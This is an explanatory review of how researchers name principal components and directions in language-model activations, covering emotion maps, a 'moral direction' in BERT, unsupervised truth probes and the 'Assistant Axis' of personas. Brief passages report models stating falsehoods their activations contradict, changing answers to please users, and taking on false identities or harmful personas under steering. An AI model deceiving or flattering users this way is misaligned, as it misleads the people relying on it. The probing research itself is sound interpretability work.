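Choi and Weber then used a Procrustes rotation to align the map with human ratings of valence and arousal, which were available for 17 of the emotion categories. This method could only turn, flip, or uniformly scale a map that already had two dimensions, whereas Guilford's rotations could stretch and recombine many factors for each hypothesis. They measured the share of variance in the ratings that the rotated map explained, then shuffled the labels 2,000 times and repeated the rotation to see how large this share would be by chance.

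The match was significant at the 5% level in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32, and 34 of 80 in the larger Llama 3 70B. About one layer in 20 would pass by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their results are not independent, but a match in most of Gemma's layers is unlikely to be an accident.

Like the agreement among Russell's maps, this match is evidence for a plane, but not for the names of its axes, because the map would fit ratings of positive and negative affect equally well. A single number for both dimensions can also hide a poor match on one of them, such as arousal.

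The plane also accounts for only a small part of the variance in Gemma. Choi and Weber measured how evenly the distances spread over different dimensions and got a participation ratio of about 17. The ratio equals the number of dimensions when all of them have the same variance, and 20 emotions can span at most 19 dimensions. At 17, the two largest dimensions together can hold at most about a fifth of the variance.

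On their maps the emotions form a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Sun and colleagues reported a circle in the same collection of comments. They measured how circular the layout was by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The best layers scored 4.1 for Llama and 3.1 and 2.8 for the Qwen models. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score 2.8, so only Llama's score is clear evidence of a ring. Regression also pulls each emotion towards its rated position, so the layout partly reproduces the ratings. Choi and Weber's map used no ratings, so its shape is better evidence about the activations.

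But the V may partly be an arch, because understating long distances can bend a line into a horseshoe. A classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the average accuracy in Gemma was above 90% in every layer, so this measure barely separates long distances from very long ones. Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with distances based on cosines and again found a significant match with the ratings, so the match doesn't depend on the accuracy ceiling. The match is still hard to interpret because the human ratings also form a V, and an arch produced by valence alone could match them well.

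Choi and Weber also used their classifiers to steer Llama 3 70B towards joy or anger while it wrote single sentences. Three people who didn't know the conditions rated the sentences from 1 (negative) to 10 (positive). Joy sentences averaged 7.3 and anger sentences 1.1, but the anger sentences were mostly incoherent, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. A direction fitted to a label also picks up whatever accompanies that label in the training texts, such as the swearing in angry Reddit comments.

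### Variance, correlation and the penalty between them

PCA finds the direction w that maximises the variance of the scores Xw, where each row of X is an activation vector. Least squares uses the same activations to find the direction whose scores correlate most strongly with the ratings y. We can therefore use regression to check whether a linear readout of the activations can predict the ratings.

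Ridge regression lies between the two. Because the scores on different components are uncorrelated, it has a simple solution for each component j:

β̂ⱼ = zⱼᵀy / (zⱼᵀzⱼ + γ)

Here zⱼ holds the scores on component j and γ is the weight of the penalty. When γ is zero, this is least squares, which divides by the component's variance, so low-variance components can contribute as much as high-variance ones. When γ is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every component, and the coefficients become proportional to zⱼᵀy. The direction is then the one whose scores have the largest *covariance* with the ratings, which increases with both correlation and variance. It is also the sum of the emotion vectors weighted by their centred ratings. If half the emotions are rated 1 and half −1, the direction becomes the difference of means.

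A component with a large variance can correlate less with valence ratings than one with a small variance. In an invented example, component 1 has a variance of 9 and correlates with the ratings at 0.3, while component 2 has a variance of 1 and correlates with them at 0.9.

| Method | What it maximises | Angle from component 1 | Variance of scores | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
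| PCA | variance | 0° | 9.0 | 0.30 |
| Ridge, very large penalty | covariance | 45° | 5.0 | 0.57 |
| Least squares | correlation | 84° | 1.1 | 0.95 |

A researcher using PCA might conclude that valence is a minor influence in this network, while one using least squares might report an almost perfect valence direction. Both would describe the data correctly. Two researchers using ridge regression could report "valence directions" nearly 40 degrees apart because they chose different penalties.

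The variance of activations along a direction and their correlation with ratings don't show whether the network uses that direction. Later layers could amplify a direction with little variance, and the direction with the most variance could have no effect on them.

### Frequency, concreteness and no arousal

Hollis and Westbury (2016) encountered this contrast in *The principals of meaning*, before today's kind of language model existed. They studied word vectors that Google had trained to predict which words occur near each other in news articles. They compared the 300-number vectors of 12,344 words with eight properties of those words, including valence, arousal, dominance, concreteness and frequency of use.

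They decided in advance that a dimension could take a property's name only if it correlated more strongly with that property than any other dimension did, and if no other property correlated more strongly with it. They also ran the analysis on word vectors with shuffled values, which produced almost no significant correlations.

Only one of the 300 original dimensions correlated strongly enough with a property to be named after it (concreteness, at 0.39), even though each property correlated reliably with at least half of the dimensions. After PCA, four components could be named. PC1 correlated with word frequency (0.42), PC2 with concreteness (0.64), PC5 with valence (0.50) and PC7 with dominance (0.38). Valence is the fifth component here but the first in Claude because this PCA used words of every kind, including "rotor" and "duct", rather than emotion words.

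None of the 300 components justified the name "arousal", but 37 correlated reliably with arousal ratings. A regression could combine them, and Hollis and Westbury cite studies that accurately predicted arousal ratings from similar vectors. The vectors therefore contain information about arousal, spread across several components.

Hollis and Westbury's rules are stricter than naming a component by reading the words at each end, but they only pick the best name from a list of eight. Hollis and Westbury named PC1 "frequency" although frequency and PC1 share only 18% of their variance. PC4 correlated almost equally with word length (0.35) and the age at which people learn a word (0.36), so neither name qualified. They then multiplied the two properties to make a measure of "specificity", which correlated with PC4 at 0.43 and met the rules. The higher correlation is weaker evidence for this name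 than it looks, because if length and age of learning correlate at 0.4, adding them on equal scales would produce a correlation with PC4 of 0.42, whatever the sum meant.

Arousal can be one of the first principal components when word vectors are built differently. *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning* arranged words so that synonyms point in similar directions and antonyms in opposite ones. The first component runs from good to bad and the second from calm to exciting, with "serenity" scoring as good and very calm. A model that learns from neighbouring words may instead place antonyms close together, because they often appear in similar sentences.

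### Axes made from opposites

Antonyms can also give a named direction without ratings or PCA. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, chose ten pairs of opposites for each of 28 scales. For the scale from cruel to kind, they subtracted the embedding of each word at the cruel end from that of its opposite, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its embedding and this average.

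They compared the positions of 301 words in Google's Gemma 3 models with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 across the 28 scales. These are much lower than Sun and colleagues' 0.97, but easier to trust because no coefficient was fitted to the ratings. With 301 words, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.3 on a single scale.

The name of such an axis comes from the researchers' choice of words, and the correlation tests whether the name fits. But several names may fit the same axis. When Kozlowski and colleagues ran PCA on the words' positions on all 28 scales, three components explained between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the scales were unrelated, three components would explain about 11%, apart from chance variation. The components resembled evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or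 passive), which psychologists have found in people's ratings of words since the 1950s.

Overlap between the scales also affects steering. If d is the "beautiful" axis and e is the "kind" axis, both of length 1, then moving a word w by an amount c along d changes its position along e as well:

(w + cd)·e = w·e + c(d·e)

Moving a word along one axis also shifts it along another, in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether models' answers follow this geometry. They moved the embedding of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" and prompted the model with a question about whether winter is associated more with "kind" or "cruel". The answer shifted towards "kind", and across the scales these side effects were larger where the cosine was larger. Someone who measured only kindness could therefore have misnamed the "beautiful" axis.

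Whitening reduces such side effects by rescaling the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, much as least squares divides by each component's variance. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that people's judgements of kindness and beauty overlap, so axes that remove the overlap match those judgements less well.

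## Leading components named morality and truth

In regression onto ratings, the rated concept supplies the name. PCA uses no ratings, but researchers who write the prompts can still largely determine which component comes first. This happened in two influential studies of language models, which named leading components after morality and truth.

### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a direction in BERT that orders actions from wrong to right. They inserted each verb from a list into ten questions, such as "Should I lie?", "Is it okay to lie?" and "Is it polite to lie?". A version of BERT trained to represent whole sentences turned each question into a row of numbers, and they averaged the ten rows to get one per verb.

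Schramowski and colleagues named PC1 the "moral direction". Their methods section counts 54 verbs, but the supplement lists 64. A rough sort gives 24 positive verbs ("smile", "love", "thank"), 24 negative ("kill", "slander", "pollute") and 16 mixed or neutral ("eat", "travel", "steal"). PC1 accounts for 25.64% of the variance. The paper calls this the majority, but it is about a quarter. "Kill" and "murder" are near one end of PC1, and "congratulate" and "smile" are near the other.

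They then asked people 117 yes-or-no questions about actions, some with added context, such as "kill time" as well as "kill". PC1 correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 participants in Darmstadt and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. The correlations for PC2 and PC3 were close to zero. The PC1 score also depended on context, and was −1.0 for killing people and 0.4 for killing time. But every verb in the questions except "acknowledge" was also on the list used for the PCA, so the comparison tests new contexts much more than new actions.

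They used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. The filter removed any possible next word that would bring the sentence's moral score below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%.

### Morality or general positivity?

PC1 may instead track how positive an action sounds. The list of good verbs includes "relax", "clap" and "dream", which are pleasant but hardly moral duties. Suppose a verb's activation contains a moral part and a pleasant part:

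x = m·a + v·b

Here m is how right the action is, v is how pleasant it is, and a and b are the directions in which the network represents the two. If every good verb on the list is pleasant and every bad one unpleasant, to the same degree, then m = v and

x = m(a + b)

PC1 then points along a + b, and no analysis of these verbs can separate the two parts.

The human answers don't separate them either, because people were asked what one should do, which covers prudence and enjoyment as well as morality. These are some of the published scores, all on a scale from −1 to 1:

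| Action | PC1 | Darmstadt group | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Almost everyone said yes to having savings, but few would call it a moral achievement. PC1 also ranks greeting a friend far above helping old people, which looks more like friendliness than morality. Across the ten actions that both groups approved of and the paper lists scores for, PC1 has a correlation of only about −0.15 with the Darmstadt answers. Ten examples are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they suggest the overall correlation of 0.78 comes mostly from separating approved actions from disapproved ones, which a positivity axis would also do.

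The filter's success is equally ambiguous, because toxic text is unpleasant as well as wrong. With a stricter threshold, GPT-2 completed "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with "angel in my life", and Schramowski and colleagues noted that the text became more positive.

They also repeated the PCA on three lists of 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. PC1 correlated with the human answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The difference between good and bad is prominent enough to shape PC1 for some ordinary lists, but not all. The choice of words also changed the direction of PC1 in the toy example of valence and arousal. PC1's share of the variance was similar for all three lists, at 14.1% for the list with no correlation and 14.6% and 15.5% for the others, so it did not indicate which list lacked the correlation.

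Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, translated the verbs and questions and repeated the method in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. PC1 correlated with the original human answers at between 0.74 and 0.86, but only in models trained to represent sentences. When they instead averaged the activations of the multilingual model XLM-R over each question's tokens, no language had a correlation larger than 0.30 in either direction. Whether "morality" was the first component thus depended on how the sentences were represented as well as on the verbs.

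Hämmerl and colleagues then scored film subtitles and looked at the sentence pairs whose scores differed most between two languages or models. An English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of the words "like you", while a German model scored the translation as negative. The English model also gave 0.73 to "They're dying to meet you", which they describe as positive sentiment more than a moral concern. These are selected errors, so they don't show how often the method fails, but they are more consistent with an axis that responds to positive and negative words than with one that responds to right and wrong. On a standard questionnaire about moral values, the models' scores did not match the average pattern of answers in any of the countries compared, even after Hämmerl and colleagues reworded questions that the models handled badly.

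### What newer models represent about morality

Studies of newer models distinguish approving of something from recognising that it concerns morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 models using pairs of sentences, each pair made up of an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Some pairs are moral, some involve non-moral norms, and some are descriptive. The paper computes a "stance" direction (acceptable minus unacceptable) and a "category" direction (moral sentences minus those about other norms).

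The different kinds of pair shared the stance direction in all 14 models, as expected if it represents approval in general. Adding the category direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points when the model had to complete a sentence of the form "… is a matter of". When the prompt asked for a judgement, adding it made the model's evaluations of every kind of pair less favourable, with no consistent extra effect on moral ones. The cosine between the two directions ranged from −0.01 to −0.47. A component that runs from "kill" to "smile" resembles the stance direction, so "approval" would be a safer name for it than "morality".

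Researchers have also studied whether models represent several moral concerns or only one. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these concerns correspond to "highly separable linear axes". In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), probes for 15 kinds of dilemma, each involving two concerns, averaged 94.2% accuracy. The directions for two kinds of dilemma were closer together when the dilemmas shared a concern. This is evidence against a single axis of moral relevance.

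The results are much weaker when the task is to predict people's moral judgements in detail. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used regression to predict ten human moral ratings of each text from the activations. On held-out texts, the best model explained 26% of the variance, and 34% for care and harm, the easiest concern to predict. These results are compatible with the stronger ones because telling apart texts written to illustrate different concerns is easier than predicting how strongly people think each concern applies. But they mean that separable axes are not enough to show that a model's moral categories match human ones.

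### Looking for knowledge without labels

In the other case, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read the right answers to questions from a model's activations without using any labels. They did this because a model may output a falsehood even when its activations contain the right answer, and people can't label the answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

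They turned each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ ends with "Yes" and x⁻ ends with "No". If φ(x) is the activation at the end of a text, the difference between the two activations reflects two things: one text contains "Yes" and the other "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text (μ⁺), and did the same for the "No" texts (μ⁻). The remaining difference for question i is

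dᵢ = (φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺) − (φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻)

Their simplest method runs PCA on these differences and answers each question by the sign of its PC1 score. They counted a positive score as "yes" or as "no", whichever gave higher accuracy. Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, PC1 was right 70.1% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. They concluded that truth is a "salient" feature, one that often lies along a direction of high variance.

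Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reached 71.2%. It trains a probe to assign each text a probability p of being true, and minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the probabilities of the two opposite answers to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. They also gave one model, UnifiedQA, examples with wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% to 83.8%).

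### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that these methods can find features unrelated to truth. They used film reviews, where the "knowledge" is whether a review is positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, PC1 then separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Some CCS probes also separated the prompts by the random word, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

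This happens because the network represents the difference between "positive" and "negative" differently before "Banana" than before "Shed". Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same random word, so subtracting one from the other cancels the word's direct effect but leaves this indirect one. Subtracting one average for all the prompts cannot remove it either.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt mentioned that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random, but PC1 followed it and ignored the review. A simple model shows how sudden the switch can be. Let tᵢ be 1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative, and let hᵢ record Alice's opinion in the same way. Then

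dᵢ = 2tᵢa + 2hᵢb

If a and b are at right angles and the opinions are unrelated to the reviews, the variances along the two directions are 4‖a‖² and 4‖b‖². If b is even slightly longer than a, PC1 points exactly along b. With b 10% longer, PC1 contains no information about truth, even though truth still accounts for 45% of the variance. The visualisations from Chinchilla are consistent with this, since the activations formed two groups by Alice's opinion, and each group was divided again by the review.

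Even the name "Alice's opinion" goes beyond what the experiment establishes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature might only reflect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice in the prompt.

Their theoretical argument explains why the conditions in CCS do not prevent such mistakes. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. Any such property therefore satisfies the conditions perfectly. This proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. PCA doesn't use these conditions, yet its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Farquhar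 and colleagues took this as a sign that both methods mostly find whatever is most prominent in the contrast pairs.

Adding further logical conditions may not help, because models also represent what other people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be as consistent as the truth.

PCA succeeded in some experiments. In one, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes tracked her answers, but PC1 remained accurate. In another, which had no planted distraction, an instruction to interpret questions literally made PC1 considerably more accurate in Chinchilla, but the effects were less consistent in other models.

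*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar contrast pairs and subtracting each group's average. This could remove the effect of "Banana" and "Shed", but it would also remove the effect of truth if the groups matched the correct answers.

### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Prominent distractions are still a problem in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added irrelevant features, such as a character who agreed with one of the solutions. They tested PCA, CCS and several methods based on prompting. Performance fell most when the added features were most prominent, and no method was reliable.

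They also used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a newer method on an extreme case, in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model did not associate the sun with quality.

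Supervised probes avoid some of these failures because they are trained on examples labeled for the concept, but the direction they find still depends on the prompts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. The directions from these two kinds of prompt were almost at right angles to each other, while directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

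The layer mattered too. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it measured whether terms such as Paris and France belong together, regardless of the word "not". In the middle layers it handled both kinds correctly. Someone who tested only plain statements would have seen near-perfect accuracy in the early layers and called the direction "truth".

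*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that some models have no consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They trained probes on five types of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe for any one type worked well on the others, but nearly all failed to detect cases where the model changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all the types together, including these cases, succeeded, so a general direction existed even though training on narrower data had not found it.

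Including ethics makes the name "truth" less certain. The ethical examples used by Ying and colleagues contrast acceptable behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, with unacceptable behaviour. If a probe trained on facts also separates good conduct from bad, it may track something broader than truth, such as whether a statement is factually or morally "right". Ying and colleagues did not test this alternative. They found that steering with the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while specialised directions increased it, so the direction that predicts truth most widely may not be one the model uses to answer truthfully.

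### Changing the prompts while keeping the concept

Both the moral direction and the truth direction call for the same check: change the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the concept, and see whether the component still follows it. The changes should separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. For morality, that means including actions that are right but unpleasant, and wrong but pleasant. The scores below are invented:

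| | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | comforting a friend: 0.8 | confessing to a theft: −0.3 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | enjoying a bribe: 0.4 | torturing a prisoner: −0.9 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | −0.6 | |

Moving from wrong to right raises the average score by 0.5, while moving from unpleasant to pleasant raises it by 1.2. "Positivity" would therefore be the better name, although the component also carries some information about morality. A real test would need many actions in each cell and several wordings of each action. The equivalent test for truth would cross correct and incorrect answers with Alice's opinion, the political leaning of the statement, and the presence of "not".

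Researchers should also recompute the component from each set of prompts. If w and u are the directions from two sets, and S is the covariance matrix of the activations on a third set of texts, the correlation between the two sets of scores on those texts is

r = wᵀSu / √(wᵀSw × uᵀSu)

This measure is more informative than the ordinary cosine, which gives equal weight to directions along which the texts hardly vary. Ying and colleagues used it to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another. It accounted for 98% of the variation in performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

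Schramowski and colleagues replaced their verbs with other things one should and shouldn't do, and the new PC1 correlated at 0.92 with the original. The new list was still divided into dos and don'ts, so unless it included pleasant but wrong actions and unpleasant duties, an axis that tracked positivity rather than morality would also have produced a high correlation.

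## The Assistant Axis in the space of personas

A chatbot's default character is easier to record than morality or truth, because researchers can question the model without giving it a role. Lu and colleagues named PC1 "Assistant-like" and used such recordings to check the name. They then replaced PC1 with a direction calculated from the default character, which they called the Assistant Axis. Readers have often treated the two directions as the same.

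### 275 characters in three models

Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and to write five prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role from each model. Another language model sorted the responses. In "fully role-playing" responses, the model never mentions being an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" ones, it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded responses in which the model refused or ignored the role.

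For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the "fully" and "somewhat" responses. A role with at least ten responses of each kind contributed two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The PCA used between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

To compare the components they had named, they correlated how strongly each role went with them in each pair of models:

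| | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like | above 0.92 for every pair |
| PC2 | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
| PC3 | solitary to relational? | empathetic to blunt? | passionate to robotic? | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma |

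The question marks are in the original. Some of the disagreement further down the table may be due to rotation, since two models can share a plane while PCA places the axes differently within it. The agreement on PC1 shows that PC1 isn't specific to one model. But all three models played the same list of roles, so their agreement doesn't show that another list would give the same component.

The default character provides a better test of the name, because PCA used only the role vectors. On PC1, the default lies close to one end, at 0.03 of the roles' range. On the other nine of the first ten components, it lies between 0.27 and 0.50 of the range from the nearest end. PC1 failed this test in a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the default did not lie at either end and PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others.

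### Replacing the component with a difference of means

If a is the average activation of the default character, and f₁ to fₘ are the "fully role-playing" vectors, the Assistant Axis is

v = a − (f₁ + … + fₘ)/m

Lu and colleagues used this direction for their main experiments. They recommend it to other researchers because PC1 might not have the same meaning in every model.

The cosine between the axis and PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each of the three models, and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.015, so the similarity is not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, the same as the angle between valence and positive affect, and at that angle only half of the axis's squared length lies along PC1.

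The two directions differ because centring removes whatever all the roles have in common, so PCA finds only the differences among them, such as those between a bard and an engineer. The difference of means keeps what the roles share, so if every role prompt made the answers more personal, that would become part of the axis.

"Assistant-like" is a hypothesis about PC1, and it is false for Llama 3.1 70B. For the difference of means, the name is part of the definition, because the direction points from the average role to the default in any model. As with regression onto ratings, the evidence has to come from what the direction predicts or does.

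A difference of means is also more stable. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the axis for Qwen 3 32B with 30 of the 275 roles and 50 of the questions. Their axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, nearly the same as the 0.969 between two of their own independent runs. An average over 30 roles is evidently close to the average over all 275. Their result replicates only the difference of means, not PC1, which depends on how the roles differ from each other.

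Yoo and colleagues then translated the prompts into 30 other languages and computed an axis in each. The cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The axes from two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference from English. Each of the 31 directions separates the default from the roles in its own language, so any of them could equally be called the Assistant Axis.

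### Two directions with one name

In the abstract of their January 2026 preprint, Lu and colleagues write that "the leading component of this persona space" is an Assistant Axis. In a later abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they say only that they find an Assistant Axis "in their activation space", and they omit the claim that the axis is present in models before assistant training. They may have made these cuts for length, but the new wording fits their definition better.

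In Anthropic's summary of the research, the main text gives the name "Assistant Axis" to the leading component, while a figure caption defines the axis as a difference of means. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss which entities associated with a language model might count as minds. They describe the Assistant Axis as PC1, and mention in a footnote that one experiment used a "slightly refined" axis, which could be almost 45 degrees away from PC1. They treat the evidence for a low-dimensional space of personas as promising but limited, since it came from a single study.

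### What the "somewhat" vectors add

The sample may have helped make Assistant-likeness the first component. Many roles contributed both a "somewhat" vector, from responses in which the model still calls itself an AI, and a "fully" vector, from responses in which it doesn't. The data therefore has a built-in contrast between an AI and a character.

The published totals show how large this group must have been. With 275 roles, there can be at most 275 vectors of each kind, so any total above 275 must include roles that contributed two:

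| Model | Role vectors | Roles that contributed both kinds | Share of "somewhat" vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | at least 173 | 39% to 61% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | at least 188 | 41% to 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | at least 102 | 27% to 73% |

Let D be the difference between the average "somewhat" vector and the average "fully" vector, and let q be the share of "somewhat" vectors. The split between the two groups then contributes a variance of

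q(1 − q)‖D‖²

along D. This is largest when q is one half. In Qwen, q(1 − q) is at least 0.24, and the maximum is 0.25. For a given D, the sample therefore gave this contrast nearly as much variance as any mixture of the two kinds could.

How much this matters depends on how long D is relative to the differences among roles, which Lu and colleagues do not report. Their appendices on persona space and on the comparison between PC1 and the axis do not include a PCA without the "somewhat" vectors, though this would require no new data. The difference of means avoids the problem because it uses only "fully" vectors.

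### Other lists, other first components

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, show more directly how much PC1 depends on the roles. They used the same 240 questions and also collected 1,200 responses per role, but wrote a new list of 75 roles, with 15 at each of five social levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. They averaged all of a role's responses into one vector, so their table has no split between "fully" and "somewhat".

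They analysed Qwen 3 32B, among other models, at the same middle layer that Lu and colleagues used. PC1 accounts for 46% of the variance and runs from small-scale to large-scale roles. Its cosine with the difference between the averages for large-scale and small-scale roles is 0.98. The default Assistant is no longer at one end, and scores higher than 44% of the roles on this difference of means. In two smaller models, the cosine between the scale direction and an Assistant axis was 0.23 and 0.35.

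The first component therefore depends on the set of roles, even when the network and questions stay the same. The original list may contain a trace of social scale, since Qwen's PC2 for that list runs from "swarm" and "hive" to "teenager" and "amateur".

Qin and colleagues call social scale a "representational primitive", but their result depends just as much on their list of roles. They chose the roles to differ in scale, and three of their five prompts named the role's level. The ordering held with prompts that left the level out. They also shuffled the level labels and rebuilt the difference of means each time. In Qwen3-8B, 13% of the shuffles ordered the roles by their new labels at least as well as the real labels did, so a difference of means can evidently reproduce the labels used to build it even when they are arbitrary. But only about one shuffle in 900 produced a direction that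 aligned with PC1 as well as the one built from the real labels.

The leading components have different names in papers that use other lists. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a PCA of 385 trait directions in which the first two components, named intellectual and social, together explain 59% of the variance. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), PC1 runs between personas labelled "refusal" and "frustrated" and is named "behavioral constraint". PC2 is named "identity adherence", although it runs between Chinese and Indian culture, which differ in whose identity the model adopts rather than in how closely it adheres to one.

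Researchers can also use this dependence on purpose. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) runs PCA on personas chosen to be deceptive or honest and scores new texts by their position on PC1. The name for PC1 comes from the design of the sample, as with the nine stories behind the V-axis.

### Traits and the base model

Lu and colleagues support their choice of name with a second analysis, which uses 240 character traits instead of roles. For each trait, they had the models answer under prompts that encouraged it and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted one average from the other. PC1 of these trait vectors has "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. The correlation between every pair of models is above 0.81.

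This analysis has no "somewhat" vectors, so the contrast between an AI and a character cannot produce its PC1. But developers train assistants to have desirable traits, so a component that ran from desirable to undesirable traits would look much like an Assistant Axis. The paper labels PC1 "regulated" to "reactive" for Gemma and Qwen, and "agreeable" to "antagonistic" for Llama, without mentioning the Assistant.

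In Qwen, the traits closest to the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", while those at the other end include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". None of these six is among the five most extreme traits at either end of trait PC1. "Grounded" does appear at one end of trait PC2, which the researchers named "analytical" to "intuitive". The cosine between the axis and each trait component would show which component the axis most resembles.

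The comparison with the base version of Gemma is also weaker than it looks. The base model's first three components have cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the assistant version, but the base model only processed the assistant version's answers. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the words in the texts, as with the emotion stories.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described supportive and professional work, including therapy and consulting, more often and religious purposes less often. This is better evidence that the direction had a related meaning before assistant training, though the meaning was closer to "helpful professional" than to "AI assistant".

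### What steering adds to the name

Lu and colleagues also steered the trained models. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, which the models usually play while calling themselves an AI, and asked questions such as "Who are you?". When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. All three models took on new identities more often as this steering became stronger. Steering towards the Assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona.

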